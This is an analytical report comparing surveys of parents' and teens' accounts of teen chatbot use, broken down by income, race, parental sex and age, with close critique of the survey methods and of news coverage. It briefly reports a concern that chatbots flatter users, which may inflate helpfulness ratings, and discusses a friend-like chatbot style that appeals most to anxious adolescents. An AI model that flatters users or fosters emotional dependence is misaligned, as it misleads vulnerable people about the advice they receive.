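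In the same survey, 92% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND's researchers warn that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people rather than the quality of the advice.

Moore and colleagues begin with an invented case that shows what a blanket "no" would rule out. A girl lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a friend, tells a chatbot that she can't sleep, and is calm 20 minutes later. If she would otherwise have woken her mother, the chatbot has replaced a better conversation, but it has probably helped if she would have lain awake until six. None of these surveys compares teens who use chatbots with similar teens who don't have the option, so they can't show which outcome is more common.

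Teens who know that a parent disapproves may have another reason to keep quiet about using chatbots for mental health advice. RAND found that 63% of those who sought such advice from chatbots had told nobody. That is a reason for parents to worry, because no adult can notice if the advice is bad.

### An experiment on how a chatbot talks

Pew asked about emotional support from chatbots as a single category, but an experiment suggests that parents' views may depend on how the chatbot talks. Kim and colleagues recruited 284 pairs of a parent and an adolescent aged 11 to 15 through a crowdsourcing platform. Each person read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates. The conversations were almost equal in length, and in both the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the group.

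They differed in style. The "relational" chatbot spoke like a friend, telling the student "I've got your back no matter what happens". The "transparent" one was kind but more formal, and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings. Participants then chose the one they preferred:

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 67% | 53% |
| Transparent | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally | 19% | 18% |

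Parents chose the transparent chatbot about twice as often as adolescents did, which fits the idea that parents are more wary of a machine that acts like a friend. Still, more than half of the parents preferred the relational chatbot. These figures exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, though only 16 parents wanted neither.

That differs greatly from Pew's survey, in which 58% of parents said they were not okay with teens using chatbots for emotional support. Several things may explain the difference. Nearly all the parents in the experiment had used chatbots, and 52% had used companion apps, so they were unusually comfortable with AI. They were also choosing between two conversations in which nothing went wrong. And the paper describes their choice inconsistently, in one place as a preference for their adolescent and in another as a preference for their own lives. If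 parents were choosing for themselves, the result is weak evidence of what they would accept for a child. Like Pew's report, the paper also compares the generations only by overall percentages, even though the researchers had both answers from each family.

The adolescents' ratings partly support the parents who chose the transparent style. On a five-point scale, adolescents felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 for the transparent one) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64). Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful, so a chatbot might be able to offer support without encouraging attachment. That reading is generous, because the relational chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88, a wider difference than for trust, and the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the two were equally helpful.

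Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents rated their family relationships as worse. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, and the adolescents in the study read conversations instead of having their own. Still, the style that many parents liked appealed most to anxious adolescents, who may be more likely to come to depend on it.

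## Differences by household income, race and ethnicity

Pew sorts families into three bands by yearly household income: under $30,000, $30,000 to $74,999, and $75,000 or more. Parents in the top band are more likely to say that their teen uses chatbots. This may be because their teens use chatbots more, so it doesn't show that richer parents know more about what their teens do. It also doesn't show whether the gap between parents' and teens' reports is narrower in richer families, or whether richer parents accept more uses of chatbots.

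### Reported use and the gap at each income level

McClain and colleagues give the parents' figures by income and Faverio and Sidoti give the teens', but neither report puts them side by side. Both cover the same households, 300 in the lowest band, 431 in the middle one and 727 in the highest, so it is fair to subtract one from the other:

| Household income | Parents who say their teen uses chatbots | Teens who say they do | Gap | Margin of error of the gap |
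|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 42% | 56% | 14 points | About 11 points |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 42% | 60% | 18 points | About 8 points |
| $75,000 or more | 54% | 66% | 12 points | About 6 points |

The margins of error in the last column combine Pew's margins for parents and teens in each income band, assuming the two samples are independent. With these margins, the gap is between 3 and 25 points in the lowest band, 10 and 26 in the middle band, and 6 and 18 in the highest. Parents therefore report less use than teens at every income level.

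The survey doesn't show that the gap varies with income. The gap doesn't rise or fall steadily from band to band, and the largest difference, between 18 points in the middle band and 12 in the highest, has a margin of error of about 10 points. The true margin is probably smaller, as it is for the overall gap. It would be about 5 points in the extreme case where every parent who said "yes" was right. The 6-point difference would just exceed that, but it comes from four rounded percentages and could be as small as 4 points. The gap may still differ moderately between bands, and a sample this size could easily miss that.

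Higher-income parents report more teen chatbot use at least partly because their teens use chatbots more. From the lowest income band to the highest, parents' reports of use rise by 12 points and teens' by 10, so higher use among teens could explain most of the rise in parents' reports. From the middle band to the highest, parents' reports also rise by 12 points, but teens' rise by only 6. Faverio and Sidoti treat the 10-point difference among teens as real, but say that teens in the middle band do not differ from those in either of the other bands.

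Families with incomes of $75,000 or more make up half of the sample but roughly three-quarters of the weighted results, which is why the overall 51% is much closer to 54% than to 42%. The published 13-point gap therefore mostly describes these families.

Pew has not published how many parents in each income band answered "no" or "not sure", or had never heard of chatbots. Two bands with the same gap could therefore differ in how many parents are mistaken and how many don't know whether their teen uses chatbots.

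### Talking, and parents' own use of AI

The share of parents who ever talk with their teen about chatbots is 43% in the lowest income band, 50% in the middle and 56% in the highest. The 13-point difference between the lowest and highest bands is too large to attribute to chance, but the middle band does not clearly differ from either.

Pew gives no reason for this. In the Brookings Institution podcast episode *Teens are using AI—but not how we think* (2026), host Nicol Turner Lee suggested several possible reasons to Monica Anderson of Pew. Higher-income parents may have more time to sit down with their children, or may come across AI more often at work or in the news. These were guesses, and Anderson did not say that Pew had tested them.

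*Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026), a RAND study based on surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teens aged 12 to 18, reports that parents with higher incomes use AI more and encourage their teens to use it more. That fits the idea that parents who use chatbots themselves find it easier to raise the subject. But Pew's measure of talking is broader than encouragement, because it would also count a parent who tells a teen to stay away from ChatGPT.

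According to the RAND report's main summary, parents' habits and encouragement "are contributing" to an income gap in teens' use of AI for schoolwork. A shorter description of the report uses "could contribute", which is safer because higher-income teens may, for example, attend schools that teach with AI, and their parents may be encouraging something already under way. CRPE's *AI is moving fast but school responses and parent opinions are not* describes a spring 2025 University of Southern California survey in which students from higher-income families were more likely to use AI and to be exposed to it.

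For schoolwork, Pew found a difference in the opposite direction. One in five teens in the lowest income band said they do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 15% in the middle band and 7% in the highest. Among teens who use chatbots, the shares are about 36%, 25% and 11%. The two organisations' findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because higher-income teens could be more likely to use a chatbot for schoolwork but less likely to depend on it for most assignments. Anderson told the Brookings Institution that Pew has no definitive answer for why heavy use for schoolwork differs by income.

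In the lowest income band, 58% of parents did not say that their teen uses chatbots, and a fifth of teens do most of their schoolwork with one. It is unknown how often both are true in the same family, but parents who are unaware of their teen's chatbot use are probably more likely to be missing heavy use for schoolwork in this band than in the top one.

### Acceptance by income

These are the shares of parents in each band who would be okay with their teen using a chatbot for each purpose:

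| Use | Under $30,000 | $30,000 to $74,999 | $75,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67% | 70% | 83% |
| Fun or entertainment | 55% | 59% | 73% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 56% | 63% | 68% |
| Summarising an article, book or video | 62% | 56% | 66% |
| Help with schoolwork | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Getting news | 49% | 45% | 52% |
| Casual conversation | 28% | 22% | 30% |
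| Emotional support or advice | 30% | 16% | 18% |

Higher-income parents are more open to chatbots for information and for fun. On both, the highest income band is 13 to 18 points above the other two, with a margin of error of 7 or 8 points for each comparison. The 12-point difference between the highest and lowest bands on images and videos also exceeds its margin of error. Parents' views on chatbots for schoolwork barely differ by income, even though heavy use for schoolwork is about three times as common among the lowest-income teens as among the highest-income teens.

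Some of these differences may come from the 4% of parents who have never heard of chatbots, because the table counts them as not accepting any use. If all of them were in the two lower income bands, they would make up about 16% of the parents there. About 82% of the remaining parents in those bands would then accept teens using chatbots to search for information, almost the same as the 83% in the top band. This assumption is extreme, and Pew has not published awareness by income, but lower-income parents may be less opposed to these uses than the table suggests.

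### Emotional support in the lowest band

Emotional support is the exception. Among parents with household incomes under $30,000, 30% would be okay with their teen using chatbots for it, compared with 16% in the middle income band and 18% in the highest.

The 30% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. It is 12 points above the figure for the highest income band and 14 points above the figure for the middle band, and both gaps exceed their margins of error, which are about 8 and 9 points. Pew's margins apply to percentages near 50% and would be smaller for lower percentages like these, so this test is stricter than necessary.

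Eight uses and three income bands give 24 possible comparisons. At 95% confidence, about one of them would appear statistically significant by chance even if income made no difference. A difference as large as the 12 points seen here would occur by chance roughly one time in a thousand, so the result is probably not a fluke.

The poorest parents are more accepting of emotional support than parents in the middle and highest income bands, who differ little from each other. McClain and colleagues call the pattern "reversed" in a chart heading, which could suggest a steady decline across all bands. Only the poorest parents accept emotional support about as readily as casual conversation (30% and 28%), and even among them, 70% did not say they would be okay with emotional support. In the top band, acceptance drops from 30% for casual conversation to 18% for emotional support.

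Pew offers no explanation. Professional help may be harder for these families to get, so a chatbot looks better than nothing. Hopelab's argument about barriers to care gives this some support, but it rests on research into those barriers and what young people do, not into income or what parents accept. RAND's finding that many users were already in contact with a doctor is some evidence against it.

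Familiarity with apps like Character.ai, where users chat with invented characters, doesn't explain the 30% very well. Faverio and Sidoti report that 15% of teens in the lowest income band use Character.ai, compared with 7% in the highest, which could suggest that parents accept what their teens already do. But 13% of teens in the middle band also use it, and their parents are no more accepting of chatbot use for emotional support than the richest parents are. Pew has not published teens' use of chatbots for emotional support by income, so this comparison relies on Character.ai use instead.

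### Race and ethnicity

Black parents are the most open to several uses, and the parents' differences often run in the same direction as the teens':

| Use | | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting news | Parents OK with it | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| | Teens who have done it | 29% | 20% | 15% |
| Emotional support or advice | Parents OK with it | 27% | 18% | 17% |
| | Teens who have done it | 21% | 13% | 8% |
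| Summarising | Parents OK with it | 74% | 60% | 62% |
| | Teens who have done it | 50% | 45% | 37% |
| Help with schoolwork | Parents OK with it | 66% | 60% | 54% |
| | Teens who have done it | 60% | 62% | 49% |
| Fun or entertainment | Parents OK with it | 71% | 60% | 72% |
| | Teens who have done it | 51% | 49% | 44% |

The largest difference is on news, where Black parents are 18 points more accepting than White parents and 14 points more than Hispanic parents. Black parents are also 9 or 10 points more accepting than these groups on emotional support. That gap is close to the smallest the survey can detect, but McClain and colleagues report it as a real difference. Fun is the only use in the table on which Hispanic parents differ from all the other groups, being at least 11 points less accepting. The teens' figures for fun show no statistical difference.

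Each pair of rows describes roughly, but not exactly, the same families, because Pew groups parents by their own race or ethnicity and teens by theirs. For example, the sample includes 467 Hispanic parents and 492 Hispanic teens.

Black parents' greater openness predates Pew's study. Axios' *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop* (2024) describes an earlier survey in which parents of Black teens were more optimistic about what generative AI would do for learning, skills and inequality in education. Parents of White teens were more worried about cheating and about biased or hateful content. Parents of Black teens were more optimistic even though Black teens in the same survey were more than twice as likely as White or Latino teens to say that a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated.

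Pew's reports don't include enough data to calculate the perception gap by race or ethnicity. They give overall chatbot use for Black teens (69%), Hispanic teens (68%) and White teens (58%), but McClain and colleagues break down parents' reports of use only by income. If Black and Hispanic parents reported use at the same rate as White parents, the gap would be about 10 points wider in their families than in White families. If they reported more use, in line with their teens, the gap would be no wider.

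Pew does not show Asian families separately because the sample contained too few of them, although their answers count towards the national figures. Pew oversampled Black and Hispanic parents but not Asian parents. Of the 1,458 parents, 1,349 are in the Black, Hispanic and White groups. The other 109 include Asian parents, parents of more than one race and any who did not state a race. Even if all 109 were Asian, the margin of error for them would be about 12 points.

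### Parents' sex and age

Fathers are more likely than mothers to accept teens using chatbots for fun (74% vs. 64%), for creating or editing images and videos (72% vs. 62%) and for casual conversation (33% vs. 24%). The margin of error for these comparisons is between 6 and 7 points. Equal shares of fathers and mothers accept chatbot use for schoolwork (58%) and emotional support (18%). Only one parent per household took part, so the figures don't show how often two parents of the same teen disagree.

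Parents' age makes little difference except on emotional support, which 20% of parents under 50 accept, compared with 13% of older parents. Pew gives no margins of error for these age groups, but if the margins are similar to those for fathers and mothers, the 7-point difference is probably real.

A breakdown by the teen's age would be more useful for explaining the gap between parents' and teens' reports. Faverio and Sidoti found that 68% of 15- to 17-year-olds use chatbots, compared with 57% of 13- and 14-year-olds. Pew has not published how many parents of teens in each age group say their teen uses them.

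### Why no single trait can be read as the cause

Black and Hispanic families in the United States have lower incomes on average than White families, and parents with more education tend to earn more. Differences by income may therefore partly reflect race or education, and differences by race may partly reflect income.

The overlap between income and race can also hide a difference in chatbot use. Lower-income teens use chatbots less than higher-income teens, while Black teens use them more than White teens, despite having lower family incomes on average. In an invented example, 50% of lower-income White teens and 60% of higher-income White teens use chatbots, compared with 65% and 75% of Black teens. If a fifth of the White teens and half of the Black teens are in the lower-income group, overall use is 58% for White teens and 70% for Black teens, a gap of 12 points, although the gap at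 each income level is 15 points.

With emotional support the two patterns reinforce each other, since both Black parents and the poorest parents are more accepting. Taken at face value, though, neither figure can fully explain the other:

- If only income mattered, with 30% acceptance in the lowest band and about 17% above it, more than three-quarters of Black parents would need incomes under $30,000 for their overall figure to reach 27%. In fact, most Black households earn more than that.
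- If only race mattered, even an income band made up entirely of Black parents would reach just 27%, not 30%.

The margins of error are wide enough to weaken both arguments, and a third trait could lie behind both patterns.

Pew looked into this overlap for one of its results. Anderson told the Brookings Institution that household income does not drive the racial and ethnic differences in teens' use of chatbots for schoolwork. That statement does not cover what parents accept or whether race helps to explain the differences by income.

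Parents' education may matter as much as income or race and ethnicity. College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT, asked parents of high school students whether it is better for students to use AI than not. Parents with a graduate degree were more likely to agree than those with less education, by at least 20 percentage points. Black and Hispanic parents were more likely to agree than other groups, but only by 5 to 12 points. Some of the difference between income groups on searching for information (67% versus 83%) could come from education rather than income, but Pew has not published parents' answers by education.

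Separating these traits would require comparing, for example, Black and White parents with the same income and education. Pew's sample is too small for most such comparisons. If the 300 households in the lowest income band were split evenly among Black, Hispanic and White families, each group would have 100 parents and a margin of error of about 12 points, as large as most of the differences in question.

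## What other surveys of parents and children find

Pew's is not the only survey in which parents report less AI use than children do. Ipsos surveyed American families for Common Sense Media in spring 2024, as Madden and colleagues describe. The polling company YouGov surveyed French parents and children in June 2026 for Interface, a Berlin non-profit. This table sets both next to Pew's survey, with the French figures as reported in EconoTimes' *French Parents Underestimate 11- and 12-Year-Olds’ Weekly Use of General-Purpose AI* (2026):

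| Survey | Ages | What counted as use | Children who reported it | Parents who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Chatbots, ever | 64% | 51% |
| Common Sense Media, spring 2024 | 13–18 | Any generative AI, ever | 70% | 37%, among parents of users only |
| YouGov, June 2026 | 11–12 | General-purpose AI, weekly | 40% | 26% |
| YouGov, June 2026 | 11–12 | Any of four kinds of AI, weekly | 56% | 44% |
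| YouGov, June 2026 | 13–15 | Any of four kinds of AI, weekly | 62% | 52% |
| YouGov, June 2026 | 16–17 | Any of four kinds of AI, weekly | 70% | 61% |

### What makes two surveys comparable

The definition of AI can affect reported use more than whether a parent or a child answers. Among French 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT every week. Including voice assistants, AI built into social media and AI companions raises that to 56%. This 16-point increase is larger than the 14-point gap between children and parents on general-purpose tools. In the American study, 51% of teens had used chatbots or text generators, but 70% had used any generative AI, which also included AI-supported search engines and image and video generators.

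How often teens must use chatbots to be counted as users also affects the results. Of the teens who told Pew they use chatbots, 28% do so less often than several times a week. If Pew hadn't counted them as users, the teens' figure would have been about 46%, not 64%. Parents also need to know more to answer a question about weekly use, because they can't learn how often a teen uses ChatGPT from glimpsing it once.

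Age has a smaller but steady effect, at least in France, where weekly use rises from 56% in the youngest group to 70% in the oldest. A survey that starts at age 11 will therefore tend to find less use than one that starts at 13.

Pew and Common Sense Media both surveyed parent-child pairs, whereas YouGov surveyed 970 children and 1,138 parents, so they cannot all have been paired. When parents and children are sampled separately, part of any gap between their answers may arise because the two groups come from different kinds of families. EconoTimes reports that the parents were representative of French parents by age, gender, region and occupation. It says only that the sample of children was large enough to analyse by age group.

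How a survey treats "not sure" answers can change the result more than any of these. In the American study, 23% of users' parents were unaware, but the share rises to 62% if unsure parents are counted as unaware. EconoTimes doesn't mention a "not sure" option for French parents. If they had none, some of those who said their child used AI and some of those who said their child didn't were guessing.

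### Why the 2024 figure looks so large

Common Sense Media's study is more than two years old and covers families in the second year after ChatGPT's release. Ipsos asked parents whether, as far as they knew, their teen had ever used generative AI. Pew's wording was similar, but it asked about chatbots. Ipsos asked teens how often they had used each of four kinds of tool, with examples such as Bing, Google Gemini and DALL-E. Teens therefore had four chances to recognise something they had used, while parents had one general question containing an unfamiliar term.

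The sampling also differed from Pew's. Ipsos combined its randomly recruited KnowledgePanel with people from other sources whom it did not select at random, according to its *Gen AI use for parents and teens* (2024). Axios gives a margin of error of 3.6 points for all teens, but such margins are less reliable when part of the sample is not random.

Among parents whose teen had used generative AI, only 37% said their teen had used it, and 63% did not. The 63% is far larger than Pew's 13-point gap, but much of the difference comes from how the figures are calculated, because the 63% compares parents' answers with their own teen's and covers only families where the teen had used generative AI.

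In 100 families with the study's proportions, 70 teens would have used generative AI, and 26 of their parents (37% of 70) would say so. In the other 44 families, only the teen would report use. Those 44 are 63% of the families with a teen user but 44% of all families.

An overall gap would be smaller again, because parents who wrongly say "yes" cancel out some of those who miss real use. Suppose that 37% of the 30 parents whose teens had never used generative AI also said "yes", as they might if they were guessing. That adds 11 parents, for a total of 37, and the gap between the overall percentages is 33 points. The same answers can therefore produce very different numbers:

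| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Users' parents who did not say "yes" | 63% |
| Users' parents who said "no" | 23% |
| All families in which only the teen reported use | 44% |
| All families in which the teen reported use and the parent said "no" | 16% |
| Gap between overall percentages, if parents of non-users were guessing | 33 points |

News headlines about the study confused figures for teens who use AI and their parents with figures for all teens and parents. SAN's headline, *Most US teens using AI without parents' knowledge*, is true of teens who use AI, at 63%, but the figure for all US teens would be 44%. The Star wrote that nearly a quarter of US parents were unaware of their teen's use, but that 23% covers only parents of teens who use AI. As a share of all parents, it is about 16%.

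*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* gives a similar figure, reporting that 64% of parents did not know their teen had used generative AI. It cites Madden and colleagues, but the figure probably comes from another survey. The paper also credits them with finding that over half of students aged 12 to 18 had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, but they surveyed nobody under 13 and found that only 40% of teens had used any generative AI for school assignments. The real source may be a 2023 Common Sense Media survey they mention, which covered ages 12 to 18. Either way, the figure is unrelated to Pew's 64%.

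### French parents and younger children

The French survey also covers children too young for Pew's sample. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, writes that parents underestimate how often their children use generative AI, "especially at younger ages". Galissaire is a policy researcher at Interface, which commissioned the survey.

The gap narrows slightly with age. For weekly use of any of the four kinds of AI, it is 12 points at ages 11 and 12, 10 points at 13 to 15, and 9 points at 16 and 17. If both samples were spread evenly across the ages and behaved like random samples, each gap would have a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points. All three gaps are therefore too large to put down to chance, but the decline from 12 to 9 points could be due to chance.

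Still, the French results don't support the explanation that Pew's gap arises because teens tell their parents less as they get older. Research on parental knowledge suggests that they do tell them less, so parents of older teens should miss more of their chatbot use. In France, parents of 16- and 17-year-olds reported 87% as much use as the teens themselves did, compared with 79% for parents of the youngest group. This is a weak test, since older teens may hide more but use AI so often that their parents notice anyway.

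Several reports also misrepresented the 26% figure. Euronews' *French kids use AI far more than their parents think, survey finds* (2026) says that only 26% of parents "realise" their children are using AI. The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026) says that 40% of children aged 11 to 12 use AI tools every week "while only 26% of their parents realise they do so". A reader would naturally take this to mean that 26% of those users' parents know. If so, only about 10 in every 100 parents of 11- and 12-year-olds would be aware of weekly use.

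Galissaire instead presents the 26% as the parents' estimate of weekly use, compared with the children's 40%. That makes it a share of all parents, like Pew's 51%. If the 26 in 100 parents who report weekly use are all right, 65% of weekly users have a parent who knows. If some are wrong, the share is lower, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

### Surveys that compare something else

Two other Common Sense Media studies from 2026 questioned both generations, but neither measured whether parents know about their own child's use.

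Lake Research Partners surveyed 1,100 American children aged 12 to 17 in November 2025 (Klein, 2026, *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments*). In a March 9 press release, Common Sense Media (2026) quotes its chief executive, James Steyer, as saying that "Kids are using AI more than their parents realize". The release also announces a "major AI usage gap between parents and kids", but this means that more than two-thirds of the young people use AI regularly, compared with under half of the parents. Parents who don't use AI themselves can still know that their children do. The release offers no evidence for Steyer's claim because it gives no figure for what parents believe about their children's use.

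The European study comes closer. Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026), in *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*, report on parents and teens in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. They compare the share of parents who think that "kids and teens" use AI for a purpose with the share of teens who do. The parents' figure for schoolwork comes from a chart by the Lisbon Council that uses the same data:

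| Purpose | Parents who think kids and teens use AI for it | Teens who do |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 39% | 56% |
| Schoolwork | 59% | 48% |
| Creating images or videos | 47% | 27% |
| Personal advice | 33% | 18% |
| Companionship | 20% | 5% |

Della Volpe and colleagues conclude that parents overestimate teens' emotional uses of AI, with companionship at four times the rate that teens report. The comparison doesn't support this, because the 20% is the share of parents who say that teens use AI for companionship, not parents' estimate of how many teens do. Even if every parent knew that exactly one teen in 20 uses AI for companionship, the parents' figure could be anywhere from 0%, if they all left it out as too rare to mention, to 100%, if they all mentioned it.

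The study also contradicts itself on use for schoolwork. The text says that parents underestimate it, but by the researchers' own method they overestimate it, at 59% against 48%.

Each group's ranking of the uses is more informative. Teens most often use AI to search for information, which parents rank third, behind schoolwork and images. Both groups rank personal advice fourth and companionship last. Parents in these countries may underestimate teenagers' use of AI for search, but there is little sign that they think teenagers use it mainly for company.

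### Gaps on other subjects

Parents and teens also disagree about many things other than AI. The University of Southern California's Understanding America Study asks both groups similar questions. In an August 2026 article, *Three Things Parents Miss About Their Teens’ Lives*, researchers Amie Rapaport and Dan Silver report that 30% of teens struggled "often" or "almost always" with their mental health in the past year, while 18% of parents were concerned or very concerned about their child's mental health.

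The 12-point difference is almost the same as Pew's 13, but here teens described what they had been through, while parents described how worried they were. A father may know that his daughter had a miserable winter and no longer worry because she is better.

A second pair of questions in the same study allows a fairer comparison with Pew's. In the past year, 27% of teens said they had missed school because of mental health problems, and 18% of parents said their teen had. The parents' figure is a third lower than the teens', compared with a fifth lower in Pew's survey. Teens who had missed school reported an average of eight missed days, while parents who reported absences gave an average of five. For every 100 teens, that comes to about 216 missed days by the teens' account and 90 by the parents'.

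Parents seem more likely to notice that a teen missed school than that the teen asked a chatbot a question. They may still not know the reason for the absence, for example if the teen says it was a stomach ache.

Newswav's *Teens see social media more positively than parents, poll finds* describes a survey for the European Commission in which parents also underestimated their children's screen time. The adolescents reported an average of 4.5 hours on school days and 6.1 hours at weekends. But teens' estimates of their hours are a less reliable standard of comparison than their answers about ever having used a chatbot.

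In the same poll, 48% of teens said social media had a positive effect on their mental well-being, while 21% of parents took a positive view. That 27-point gap is about twice as wide as Pew's, but it is a difference of opinion. Parents could know everything about their children's social media use and still disagree with them about its effect.

The closest comparison comes from Pew's own survey, which also asked the same families about TikTok. The gap there was only about 2 percentage points before weighting, so the 13-point gap for chatbots does not extend to everything teens do online. TikTok is a single well-known app with its own icon, and it had been popular for years before most teens had access to a chatbot.

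### Whether the gap is changing

Besides Pew's, two surveys asked both parents and children about the child's AI use, and in both the parents' figure was lower than the children's. Neither has been repeated with the same questions, and Pew did not ask teens about chatbots in general before 2025, so there is no trend data on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Common Sense Media has begun an annual survey of AI use, but its first round questioned children, not parents.

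The best available substitute is to compare Common Sense Media's 2024 study with Pew's survey about 18 months later. In 2024, 26% of parents reported use that their teen also reported. If parents of non-users said "yes" no more often than parents of users, the share of all parents who reported use was between 26% and 37%. In Pew's survey it was 51%.

Compared with the 70% of teens who had used any generative AI, those parents' figures give a gap of 33 to 44 points in 2024. That is probably too wide to compare with Pew's gap, because many parents may not have thought of AI search results as generative AI. If parents had only chatbots in mind, their figures should be compared with the 51% of teens who had used chatbots or text generators, which gives a gap of 14 to 25 points. Even 14 points is slightly above Pew's 13, so the gap may have narrowed as parents became more aware of their teens'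 use.

The shares of parents who had heard of AI and who had discussed it with their teen were also higher in Pew's survey than in 2024. In 2024, 87% of parents had heard at least a little about generative AI, and 45% had discussed it with their teen. In Pew's survey, 96% had heard of chatbots, and 54% talked with their teen about using them.

But the change in wording could account for much of this. "Generative AI" was a technical term to many people in 2024, whereas Pew asked about chatbots and named ChatGPT. A parent who knew that a teen used ChatGPT might have answered "not sure" to the 2024 question and "yes" to Pew's. The 2024 sample also included 18-year-olds and people whom Ipsos had not recruited at random. Such differences could easily change the result by ten points.

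If the gap narrows in future, the change will also be hard to interpret. By March 2026, 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 used AI in some form, according to Common Sense Media. When almost every child has used it, parents who know nothing about their own child's use can guess "yes" and nearly always be right. If use reached 95% and every parent guessed this way, the parents' total would exceed the children's by 5 points. To find out whether parents had become better informed, researchers would have to ask both parents and children how often the child uses AI and what for, then compare the answers within each family.
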